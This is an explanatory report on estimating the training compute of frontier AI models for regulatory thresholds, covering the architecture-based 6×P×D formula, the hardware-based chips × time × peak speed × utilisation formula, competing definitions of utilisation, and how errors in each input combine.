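# Estimating the training compute of frontier AI models from hardware capacity and elapsed time

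## What training compute is and why it is often estimated rather than measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Large models take so many of these operations that people write the totals as powers of ten. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have attached legal duties to models whose totals pass 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Often nobody has recorded the total, so people have to estimate it from other facts, such as how many processors ran and for how long, or the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it.

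An AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer passes the tokens through the model to get a prediction (the forward pass), works back from the error to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters. A training run is a long series of these steps. The largest run, pre-training, builds the model's general abilities, and shorter rounds of fine-tuning usually follow. State-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors to train its model Llama 3.1 405B.

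In this report, "chips" means those processors, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and similar devices. A chip-hour is one chip for one hour. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the example of four GPUs that train for five days, which makes 20 GPU-days, or 480 chip-hours. The unit is ambiguous because a company can hold and pay for a chip for an hour without using it for training. Chip-hours also don't measure how much arithmetic took place, since a current chip does far more in an hour than a chip from ten years ago.

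FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

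### How the number of operations became a legal quantity

Regulators wanted to identify the few models that might do large-scale harm, preferably before release. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a regularity known as a scaling law, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a developer can work it out before training starts. Because compute tracks cost, a high threshold exempts small firms and most universities. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check a model's compute without seeing the model itself.

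A law that lets a regulator ask for the training compute figure before training starts relies on estimates by design, because at that point there is nothing to measure.

Nobody in this debate claims that compute measures danger directly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that algorithmic improvements in language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, so the models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Some models with worrying uses in biology need very little compute. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and defend it only as a first filter, to be followed by closer tests. This defence fits the EU rule quite well, because a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. It fits California's rule less well, because the threshold is part of the definition of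 a frontier model.

The first threshold of this kind came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 operations as the level for reporting to the federal government. No known model had reached that figure, which was roughly five times the compute estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same figure and, according to the California State Assembly's summary, added a second condition that training cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The governor vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 figure, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both EU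 figures.

| Threshold | Where it stands | Effect of passing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text | In use since August 2025; not binding on providers |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which brings duties on systemic risk | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
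| 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | California, SB 53 | A general-purpose model becomes a "frontier model" | Signed into law on 29 September 2025 |
| 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a cost above $100 million | California, SB 1047 | Would have made the model a "covered model" | Vetoed |
| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

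These rules differ on which operations to count and how exact the figure must be. There is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute, as Heim and Koessler and the law-journal article both point out.

### What a meter would record

Metering training compute means recording usage during the training run. In principle, a developer could do this in the chips, in the training software, or by logging the tokens the model processes.

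Chips have counters that can tally the instructions they execute, and monitoring tools show how busy each chip is. However, Erben and colleagues note that operators cannot currently measure GPU utilisation separately for several programs that share one chip. If a chip trains one model while answering queries with another, the reading combines the two.

A profiler is software that attaches to a model's code and adds up the operations each layer should need. Its count is partly a calculation rather than a pure measurement, because low-level optimisation routines change what the chip actually does. Epoch AI found that some profilers overcounted, some undercounted, and some skipped types of operation that had no counting rule. Chips also often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction. Some profilers count this as one operation, but chip makers usually count it as two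 in their speed figures, so mixing the two conventions gives a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

A token log is the simplest of these records. The training software records how many tokens it has processed, and the developer multiplies that count by the number of operations per token, which is calculated from the model rather than measured.

So metered and estimated compute are less distinct than the terms suggest. Erben and colleagues go further, arguing that neither of the standard methods gives the correct number of operations, because driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect the count. Still, a good log removes the biggest unknowns, which are how long the chips were actually working and how much data they processed.

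### Why there is often no reading

The clearest case for estimating training compute is a run that has not begun. In the EU, a provider should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and if the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission reasons that companies allocate computing resources well ahead and can therefore know in advance whether they will reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues think that developers typically have enough certainty one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. The estimate is still based on a plan at that point, and the actual compute may differ if chips break down or the schedule slips.

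In other cases the run is over and nobody kept usable logs. This is less likely at the largest developers, since Erben and colleagues argue that the cost of computing gives each of them a reason to track it closely. Even their raw records are awkward to use, because with 100,000 GPUs some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. The researchers suggest that regulators accept averages and totals instead of a log for every chip. Records are more likely to be missing for older and smaller projects. The Commission acknowledges that, for models already on the market before August 2025, some of the information about the training data may no longer be available.

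A developer may also have to count compute spent on someone else's hardware. If it buys a large set of practice problems and solutions that another company generated with its own model, the Commission's guidelines count the operations spent on generating the data towards the buyer's total, unless the data are publicly accessible. But those operations ran on chips the buyer has no access to, so it cannot measure them directly. Similarly, a firm that adapts another company's model may need to compare its own compute with the compute used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields describes the substitute value that the Commission provides for firms that neither know the original figure nor can estimate it.

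Finally, an outsider may want the number, such as a regulator checking a declaration, or an analyst or competitor with only public documents to go on. Developers seldom report training compute, and when they do, they often don't explain how they calculated it. To justify the 10^23 figure in its guidelines, the Commission had to calculate the compute of eight models with roughly one billion parameters itself. For two models it started from the GPU-hours on the model card (the fact sheet a developer publishes with a model), and for the other six it started from the number of parameters and tokens.

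### Counting operations from the model's design

The Commission's two starting points correspond to the two standard methods. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An architecture-based estimate ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design calls for. For most language models it comes down to a short formula, where *C* is training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens processed in training:

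*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The six comes from following one token through one training step.

- **Forward pass.** Each parameter acts as a weight on a connection. The chip multiplies the incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2*P*.
- **Backward pass.** For each layer of the model the chip makes two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can continue to the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so together they take 4*P*.

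That gives 6*P* operations per token, and multiplying by *D* gives the total. Adjusting the parameters also takes operations, but developers do it once per large batch of tokens, so the formula leaves it out.

Two models from the Commission's list illustrate the formula. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the 10^23 threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeated data count each time they are used, so training on 61 billion tokens 164 times gives a *D* of about 10 trillion.

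The formula needs correcting when the inputs are long. Most language models are transformers, which have a step called attention that relates each token to the others in the same input. Attention takes more computation per token as the input gets longer, and the formula has no term for this. The omission hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5% of the training on inputs of 131,000. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. They advise using a more detailed formula if training ever moves mainly to inputs of 100,000 tokens or more.

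Whether an input is too long for the short formula depends on the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In a standard transformer layer of width *w*, the parameters account for about 24*w*² operations per token in the forward pass, and attention over an input of *L* tokens adds about 2*wL*. The ratio of attention to parameter operations is therefore *L*/(12*w*), so the short formula is accurate enough while the input is much shorter than twelve times the width. A test in the Commission's guidelines uses the same factor of twelve but compares the input length with the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test with an input of several hundred million tokens, so the test excludes practically nothing. It was probably meant to use the width instead.

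For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, *P* should be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, entering 600 billion would overstate the training compute fifteenfold. The Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters, which is correct only because it offers the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A smaller adjustment applies when a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest. Frozen parameters require about four operations per token instead of six, because the chip doesn't have to calculate how to change them.

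With these corrections, the architecture-based formula is hard to improve on for anyone who knows *P* and *D*, but outsiders often don't. Erben and colleagues observe that developers may regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets but are typically less guarded about how heavily they used their chips. A cloud company can also see how many chips a customer has rented without knowing anything about the model. The figure that circulates for GPT-4 is a chip count, reportedly about 25,000 A100s.

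## The hardware-based formula: number of chips, hours and peak speed

A hardware-based estimate is the product of four quantities. The European Commission (2025) writes the formula as

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time they ran in seconds, *H* is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s, and *U* is utilisation, the fraction of peak performance that the chips achieved on average over that time.

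Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the run takes about 1.56 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 43.2 million chip-hours. The peak performance of an H100 is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number formats common in training. At full speed, the chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Large runs don't get near full speed. At 40% of peak, a realistic share for a language model, the total is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's 10^26.

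This calculation doesn't depend on the model's design, which is an advantage when the training method is unusual. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and searching through many possible positions before each move. A formula based on parameters and training examples would miss the large amount of computation added by the search, but the chips' running time includes it. The drawback is that nobody can tell afterwards which part of the training used which operations.

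An estimator who knows the product of *N* and *L* doesn't need their separate values. OpenAI reported training its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's database of models, multiplies this figure by 86,400 seconds per day, a 16-bit peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

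### Counting the chips

*N* should be the number of chips working on the run at any one time. The numbers companies have readily available are often larger. A developer might reserve 20,800 chips from a cloud company, find that 20,500 of them are installed and switched on, assign 20,000 to the run, and keep the other 500 as spares. Using the reserved number would make the estimate 4% too high.

Replacing broken chips with spares doesn't change *N*. Erben and colleagues give a failure rate for very large clusters of one every 30 minutes per 100,000 chips. At that rate, a run on 20,000 chips would have a hardware failure about every two and a half hours, or roughly 860 in 90 days. Even if every failure required a replacement chip, no more than 20,000 chips would be working at once, so *N* would still be 20,000 rather than the roughly 20,860 chips used over the whole run.

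A bigger mistake is to assume that a training run used every chip in its cluster. xAI's Memphis cluster reached 100,000 installed H100s in July 2024, but Erben and colleagues note that training runs don't always use a cluster's full capacity. That number therefore can't be used in the formula for a particular model without further evidence.

### Measuring the time

A run's calendar time, from the first day to the last, is longer than the time it spends training, because training stops when hardware fails or the developers have to fix something. Either can be used as *L* if *U* is averaged over the same period.

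For instance, suppose the 90-day run was paused for nine days in total and the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed during the other 81. The formula gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP with either 81 days and 40% utilisation or 90 days and 36%, the average over the full period. Combining 90 days with 40% gives 6.2 × 10^25, which is 11% too high. The Commission's definition rules out this combination, since it makes *U* the average for the "duration of use", the same period as *L*.

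Losing nine days of a 90-day run to breakdowns alone would be a lot. While Meta trained Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues estimate the resulting loss of utilisation at only about 1%, which would be less than a day in a 90-day run.

The number of chips may also change during a run. In that case, the Commission suggests, providers can apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results. Suppose the developer starts with 12,000 chips for 30 days and then uses 24,000 for 60 days:

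- 12,000 × 30 = 360,000 chip-days
- 24,000 × 60 = 1,440,000 chip-days

The total is 1,800,000 chip-days, the same as 20,000 chips for 90 days, so the estimate is again 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the final count of 24,000 chips for all 90 days overestimates the compute at 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and using 18,000, the plain average of the two counts, underestimates it at 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Finding the peak performance

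The peak speed on a datasheet is a theoretical figure. It matches a simple multiplication, which Lockwood sets out in the technical notes page *peak FLOPS*. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply grids of numbers. Each can do 512 combined multiply-and-add steps, or 1,024 operations, per tick of the chip's clock. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, this comes to 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

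The clock rate is the least certain part, because it varies with heat and power. In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a contributor works backwards from the V100's stated peak of 112 × 10^12 FLOP/s (for a slower version than the one in the ImageGPT example) to a clock rate of 1,367 MHz. This is in line with the chip's "boost" clock, the higher rate it can reach when conditions allow. If a chip runs hot and slows down, its stated peak stays the same, so the lost speed is counted as lower utilisation.

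A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. Formats with fewer bits per number are less precise but faster. According to Nvidia (2022), the H100 is twice as fast in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard in 2025, at least publicly, and 8-bit training as promising.

The Commission and Epoch AI both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Switching the example run to 8-bit numbers would therefore double its training compute to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips, the 90 days and the 40% utilisation stayed the same. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that, for a given number of operations, precision only marginally affects a model's capabilities.

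A second complication is that the peak speeds on datasheets can assume sparsity, meaning that two out of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. On its product page for the H100, Nvidia lists the 16-bit peak as 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, twice the figure in the example. An asterisk marks the number, and a footnote in an older datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that such figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. With sparsity, the chip skips the zeros and finishes in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications in the peak, so, as Lockwood points out, the chip doesn't do twice as much arithmetic.

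Epoch AI treats the higher figure as relevant only to running finished models, not to training them. Erben and colleagues allow for training with sparsity, but they would count only the operations on nonzero parameters. By that rule, the lower figure is right even for a training run that uses sparsity, because the hardware skips the multiplications by zero.

The table shows how each choice changes the result in the example. It uses the peak speeds Lockwood lists for the H100, in units of 10^12 FLOP/s, and 40% utilisation throughout. TF32, another format, runs at half the speed of the 16-bit formats.

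| Number format | Peak without sparsity | Estimate for the run | Peak with sparsity | Estimate for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 494.7 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 989.4 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 989.4 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1,978.9 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| FP8 | 1,978.9 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3,957.8 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

An estimator who overlooks the asterisk marking figures with sparsity would put a 16-bit run above California's threshold when it is well below. The mistake is easy to miss because the same numbers recur across formats. Nvidia's product page lists 989 only as the TF32 peak with sparsity, but it is also the correct 16-bit peak without sparsity.

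The chip's name may not be enough to determine its peak speed either. Nvidia sells the H100 in several versions, and the 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s figure is for the SXM version, which plugs into a special server board. The NVL version's 16-bit peak without sparsity is about 836 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so using the SXM figure for NVL chips would overstate the compute by 18%.

Finally, *U* has to be measured against the same peak speed that is used for *H*. In the example, each chip sustains about 396 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak. Either peak, multiplied by its own percentage, gives a total of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer reports 40% of the 16-bit peak and the estimator multiplies that percentage by the 8-bit peak, the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

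### Runs that mix number formats

Many runs use more than one number format. The H100's Transformer Engine switches between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations in each layer of a model. Training software also tends to do some minor steps in 32-bit, but Erben and colleagues consider these negligible compared with the matrix multiplications.

If a log shows how the chips' time was divided between formats, the right *H* is the ordinary average weighted by time. With half the time in each format, it is (989 + 1,979) / 2, or 1,484 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If the log shows how the operations were divided, the calculation is different, because the chip gets through its 8-bit operations in half the time. For a share *s* of operations in 8-bit format, the average peak is

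*H* = 1 / (*s*/*H*₈ + (1 − *s*)/*H*₁₆)

where *H*₈ and *H*₁₆ are the two peaks. With half the operations in each format, this gives about 1,319 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation of that peak, the example run comes to 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Often there is no such log. Where work in several formats shares the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, though they accept that this may overstate the total. In the example, their rule gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the half-and-half run above the 10^26 threshold. This cautious approach may suit a regulator who wants to miss as few models as possible, but it doesn't give a best estimate.

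If the format is entirely unknown, the error can be larger. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on a single V100. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores, and Epoch AI estimates that these omissions alone could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

### Averaging over different chips

When a developer trains one model on several types of chip, the Commission defines *H* as the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. It gives no corresponding rule for *U*, and averaging *U* with the same weights produces a wrong answer.

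Take a cluster of 8,000 older chips and 2,000 newer ones:

| | Chips | Peak per chip (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Speed achieved (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 40% | 3.2 × 10^18 |
| Newer type | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 20% | 1.0 × 10^18 |
| Together | 10,000 | | | 4.2 × 10^18 |

The average peak is 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the average utilisation is 36%. Multiplying these by 10,000 chips gives 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 11% more than the cluster delivers.

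Multiplying average peak speed by average utilisation gives the wrong result because the two are correlated. The newer chips have the highest peak but use the smallest share of it, and averaging the two quantities separately ignores this. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is negative here. If the utilisation figures were swapped, with the newer chips at 40% and the older ones at 20%, the cluster would deliver 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the averages would give 3.1 × 10^18, an underestimate of 13%.

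Overestimates are probably more common. When fast and slow chips work on the same training step, the fast ones may have to wait. Epoch AI also observes that memory has not sped up as quickly as processing, which makes it harder to keep a faster chip busy.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the compute from each type of chip separately and add the results, as the Commission suggests for periods with different numbers of chips. To get a single *U*, an estimator can average the values for each type, weighted by its share of total peak performance instead of its share of the chips. In the example, the older chips supply 8 × 10^18 of the 13 × 10^18 FLOP/s at full speed, so the correct average is 32.3% rather than 36%.

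### How errors combine

Because the formula is a product, percentage errors in the inputs carry over directly: if *N* is 5% too high, so is *C*. When several inputs are uncertain and their errors are independent, an overestimate in one will sometimes offset an underestimate in another. For small errors, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares, a rule known as adding in quadrature:

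*e*(*C*) = √(*e*(*N*)² + *e*(*L*)² + *e*(*H*)² + *e*(*U*)²)

where *e* stands for the relative error of each quantity.

Suppose that in the example *N* is uncertain by 3%, *L* by 5% and *U* by 15%, while the estimator is sure of *H*. Combining these errors in quadrature gives a total uncertainty of 16%, or a range of about 5.2 to 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In the worst case, all the errors point the same way and add up to about 23%. Multiplying them out exactly gives 24% upwards and 22% downwards, or 4.8 to 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the largest error dominates in quadrature, perfect records of chips and hours would only reduce the uncertainty from 16% to 15%. The developer would do better to measure utilisation more closely.

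Independence between the errors is often doubtful. Someone who uses the number of reserved chips for *N* may well also use calendar time for *L*, and both mistakes raise the estimate. Errors can also cancel. If an invoice gives the total chip-hours and the estimator overestimates the number of chips, the running time calculated from the invoice will be too low by the same factor, and the product will still be right.

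For *H*, the estimator has usually either picked the right row of the datasheet or is off by a factor of two, so it makes more sense to calculate the total once for each plausible format than to put a percentage on the error. Wide uncertainties in general are better expressed as factors than as percentages, and the same rule then applies to their logarithms. If one input could be off by a factor of two and another by a factor of three, the combined factor is about 3.7 if they are independent and six in the worst case. Epoch AI uses factors to grade the entries in its database. Its most reliable grade means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of three, and its least reliable grade allows a factor of 31.

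### Why full speed gives an upper bound

If a chip cannot exceed its peak speed, setting *U* to 1 gives the most computation that a group of chips could have done. For the example run, this upper bound is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bound can show that a run stayed below a threshold without any information about utilisation. In 16-bit format, 20,000 H100s would need at least 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a 50-day run on them could not have reached that total. A bound above the threshold proves much less. The 90-day example run would have needed 65% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations, and the bound alone cannot show whether it did.

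Because *U* is 1 for every chip here, utilisation can't vary with peak speed, so the Commission's average peak gives the exact total even when the hardware is mixed.

The bound holds only if *N* and *L* cover all the computing that the rule counts, including any work on other companies' chips. Reserved chips and calendar time are good choices here because they overstate the computing used, although that makes them unsuitable for a best estimate.

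*H* must be the peak speed for the fastest number format the chips could have used. If the developer of the 50-day run might have trained in 8-bit numbers, 20,000 H100s could have reached 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the bound no longer shows that the run stayed below that threshold. The peak speed without sparsity is enough if the rule counts only operations that the chip performs. If the rule also counted the multiplications skipped through sparsity, the bound would have to double.

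Two smaller conditions concern the chip itself. The stated peak assumes a particular clock rate, and a chip that ran 5% faster could exceed the peak by 5%. The peak also covers only the tensor cores, but an H100 has general-purpose arithmetic units too, for which Lockwood lists up to 134 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. If these units could run at full speed alongside the tensor cores, they would add about 14% to the bound, though they contribute very little in real training.

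## Utilisation: the share of peak speed assumed

Large training runs fall far short of this upper bound, so a best estimate needs a realistic value for *U*. This is often the least certain of the four inputs, because developers seldom publish it and "utilisation" can mean at least four things. Using the wrong definition can more than double an estimate.

### Why chips run below peak

A chip can reach its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory as fast as it can process them. An H100 can perform 989 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit format but can load only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. Each 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, so the chip has to perform about 590 operations with every parameter it loads. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token. The chip therefore has to process roughly 300 tokens together, or it will spend some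 time waiting for memory.

Pre-training handles thousands of tokens at a time, enough for the large matrix multiplications to run efficiently. But the smaller steps between them, such as rescaling a layer's output, perform only a few operations on each number, and updating the parameters also moves a lot of data for little arithmetic. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, ran almost 3,000 training tests on single GPUs of six types and varied the batch size, the number of text samples the chip processes together. The GPUs reached about 1% of their peak speed with one sample per batch and between 28% and 44%, depending on the type, with 128.

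Heat and power also limit the speed. In a study from Nvidia, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) recorded the clock rate of an H100 during a long series of large 16-bit matrix multiplications. The clock rate averaged 1,352 MHz, while the datasheet's peak speed is based on 1,830 MHz. At the measured rate, the chip couldn't have exceeded 74% of its peak even if its tensor cores had worked in every cycle. Epoch AI concluded in 2022 that a single GPU is very unlikely to get above 75%.

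Splitting a model across many chips adds further losses. If each chip stores only some of the parameters, it has to fetch the rest from other chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates this communication overhead at about 10–15% with 64 GPUs. Developers can also give each group of chips a different set of layers, but then the later groups are idle at the start of a batch and the earlier groups are idle at the end. With four groups, the guide estimates this idle time at about 15–25%. It also says that assigning machines at random in a cluster of 512 GPUs can make training two to three times slower by congesting the network. These are rules of thumb, and the losses vary with the network and the model.

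Utilisation depends on software as much as on hardware, so an estimator can't deduce it from the chip and the model alone. Pedersen's team describes a run on 256 H100s in which a debugging option had been left on, so the chips spent most of each step waiting for unnecessary checks. Removing the option raised utilisation 2.5-fold. In *InfraRSI* (2026), software changes alone raised average utilisation from 17.4% to 30.0% across four language-model training workloads.

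Finally, chips fail during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model pre-trained on 6,144 Nvidia B300 GPUs over 21.9 days. The run restarted 103 times. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had recovered. The run lost far more to these interruptions than the 1% that Erben and colleagues estimate for Llama 3.

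### Four quantities called utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations that a model mathematically requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. A calculation that the chips do twice counts only once.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes repeated calculations, which developers usually use to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and if there isn't enough room to store them, the chip can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, which makes HFU a third higher than MFU. In one case from Pedersen and colleagues, the training software for a video-generating model reported an MFU of 26%, while counters on the chips measured 34%. Adding the repeated forward pass to the software's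 count raised its figure to 33%.

The "GPU utilisation" in common monitoring tools, such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi, is the share of time in which the chip is running any program. It doesn't measure how much arithmetic the program does. In tests by Enskat and Wiesner on Nvidia GPUs, this figure was 40–55% with a single sample per batch, when MFU was about 1%, and it levelled off near 90% as batch size increased. On an AMD MI210, it was 100% at every batch size.

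Goodput is the share of calendar time that a run spends on training steps that contribute to the final model. It excludes time lost to crashes and restarts, and steps that the developers have to repeat after the run returns to an earlier saved copy. Beam's pre-training had a goodput of 77.0%. The lost time includes 1.7 days when the developers used the cluster for other purposes. Without those days, goodput would have been about 83%. The slow recovery after each restart doesn't reduce goodput, because the chips are training during that time, but it reduces average MFU.

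A chip can be busy almost all the time and still average far less than its peak speed. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds. The chip spends 5 seconds multiplying matrices at 70% of its peak speed, 2.5 seconds on small tasks that mostly move data through memory, and 2 seconds exchanging data with other chips. It is idle for the last half second. A monitoring tool would show the chip as busy 95% of the time. But it performs almost no counted operations outside the matrix multiplication, which amounts to 5 × 70% = 3.5 seconds of work at peak speed, so the chip averages 35% of its peak over the step.

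If the chip also repeated the whole forward pass, that 35% is its HFU, and its MFU is 35% × 6/8, or about 26%. If goodput was 90%, useful work over the full calendar period was about 24% of peak. The table applies each figure to the previous section's run of 20,000 H100s over 90 days.

| Figure used for *U* | Value | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Time busy, from a monitoring tool | 95% | 1.5 × 10^26 |
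| HFU | 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| MFU | 26% | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| MFU × goodput | 24% | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Using the monitoring tool's figure would put the run above California's threshold of 10^26, although the run performed at most about half that many operations. The choice between HFU and MFU depends on whether the relevant rule counts repeated calculations. The last row is the right comparison for an architecture-based estimate, because the formula 6 × *P* × *D* also leaves out repeated calculations. It leaves out discarded steps too if *D* covers only the tokens that contributed to the final model.

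### Calculating MFU from training speed

Developers usually calculate MFU from the number of tokens that a run processes per second:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak performance)

The operations per token are six times the number of parameters, plus a term for attention that many developers set at 12 × layers × width × input length. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies this formula to a model with eight billion parameters and inputs of 8,192 tokens. The parameters account for 4.5 × 10^10 operations per token and attention for another 1.3 × 10^10. An H100 that processed 7,000 tokens of this model per second would have an MFU of 41%.

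Conventions for counting attention operations differ. Beam's developers left them out because they made up only about 2% of the operations in pre-training. For the eight-billion-parameter model, leaving them out would cut the MFU from 41% to 32% at the same speed. The usual attention term also overstates the necessary work for most language models. It assumes that each token attends to the whole input, but in these models a token attends only to the tokens before it, which roughly halves the work.

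MFU also depends on the period over which it is measured. The figures in *InfraRSI* come from only 20 updates, after the software had warmed up. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on language models for Turkish law, excludes the time spent saving and testing the model. Such figures describe a run in its best condition rather than its average over calendar time.

MFU can exceed 100% when a developer trains in a 4-bit format but divides by the chip's 16-bit peak speed, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out. Such a figure can still be useful for comparing training speeds.

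A hardware-based estimate that uses MFU gives the same result as the architecture-based estimate, because multiplying MFU by the number of chips, the time and the peak speed leaves only the number of tokens times the operations per token. If a developer has miscounted the operations per token, the two estimates will agree but contain the same error.

### Comparing calculated values with on-chip counters

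Counters on the chip provide a more independent check. Nvidia's GPUs record the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. Pedersen and colleagues multiply this share by the ratio of the actual clock rate to the maximum to estimate utilisation without any information about the model. This estimate is closer to HFU than to MFU, because the counters include repeated calculations. They also include some padding, since the chip processes matrices in fixed-size blocks and fills incomplete blocks with zeros.

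The researchers first tested the method on matrix multiplications for which they knew the exact number of operations. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format. The counters typically gave values one to two percentage points too high. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of the results for every combination were within two percentage points of the true value.

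They then compared the counters with the MFU that training software had reported for 608 real jobs, which used 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The averages were nearly the same, at 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software. But for individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and their correlation was only 0.53.

The largest discrepancies came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software calculated an MFU of 54%, while the counters showed 26%. The model was a mixture-of-experts design that shortened the list of numbers for each token from 2,048 to 512 before passing it to the experts, the parts of the model that each process only some of the tokens. The software had counted operations as if the list still had its full length. Correcting this lowered the MFU to 18%. The same mistake would have made an architecture-based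 estimate almost three times too high.

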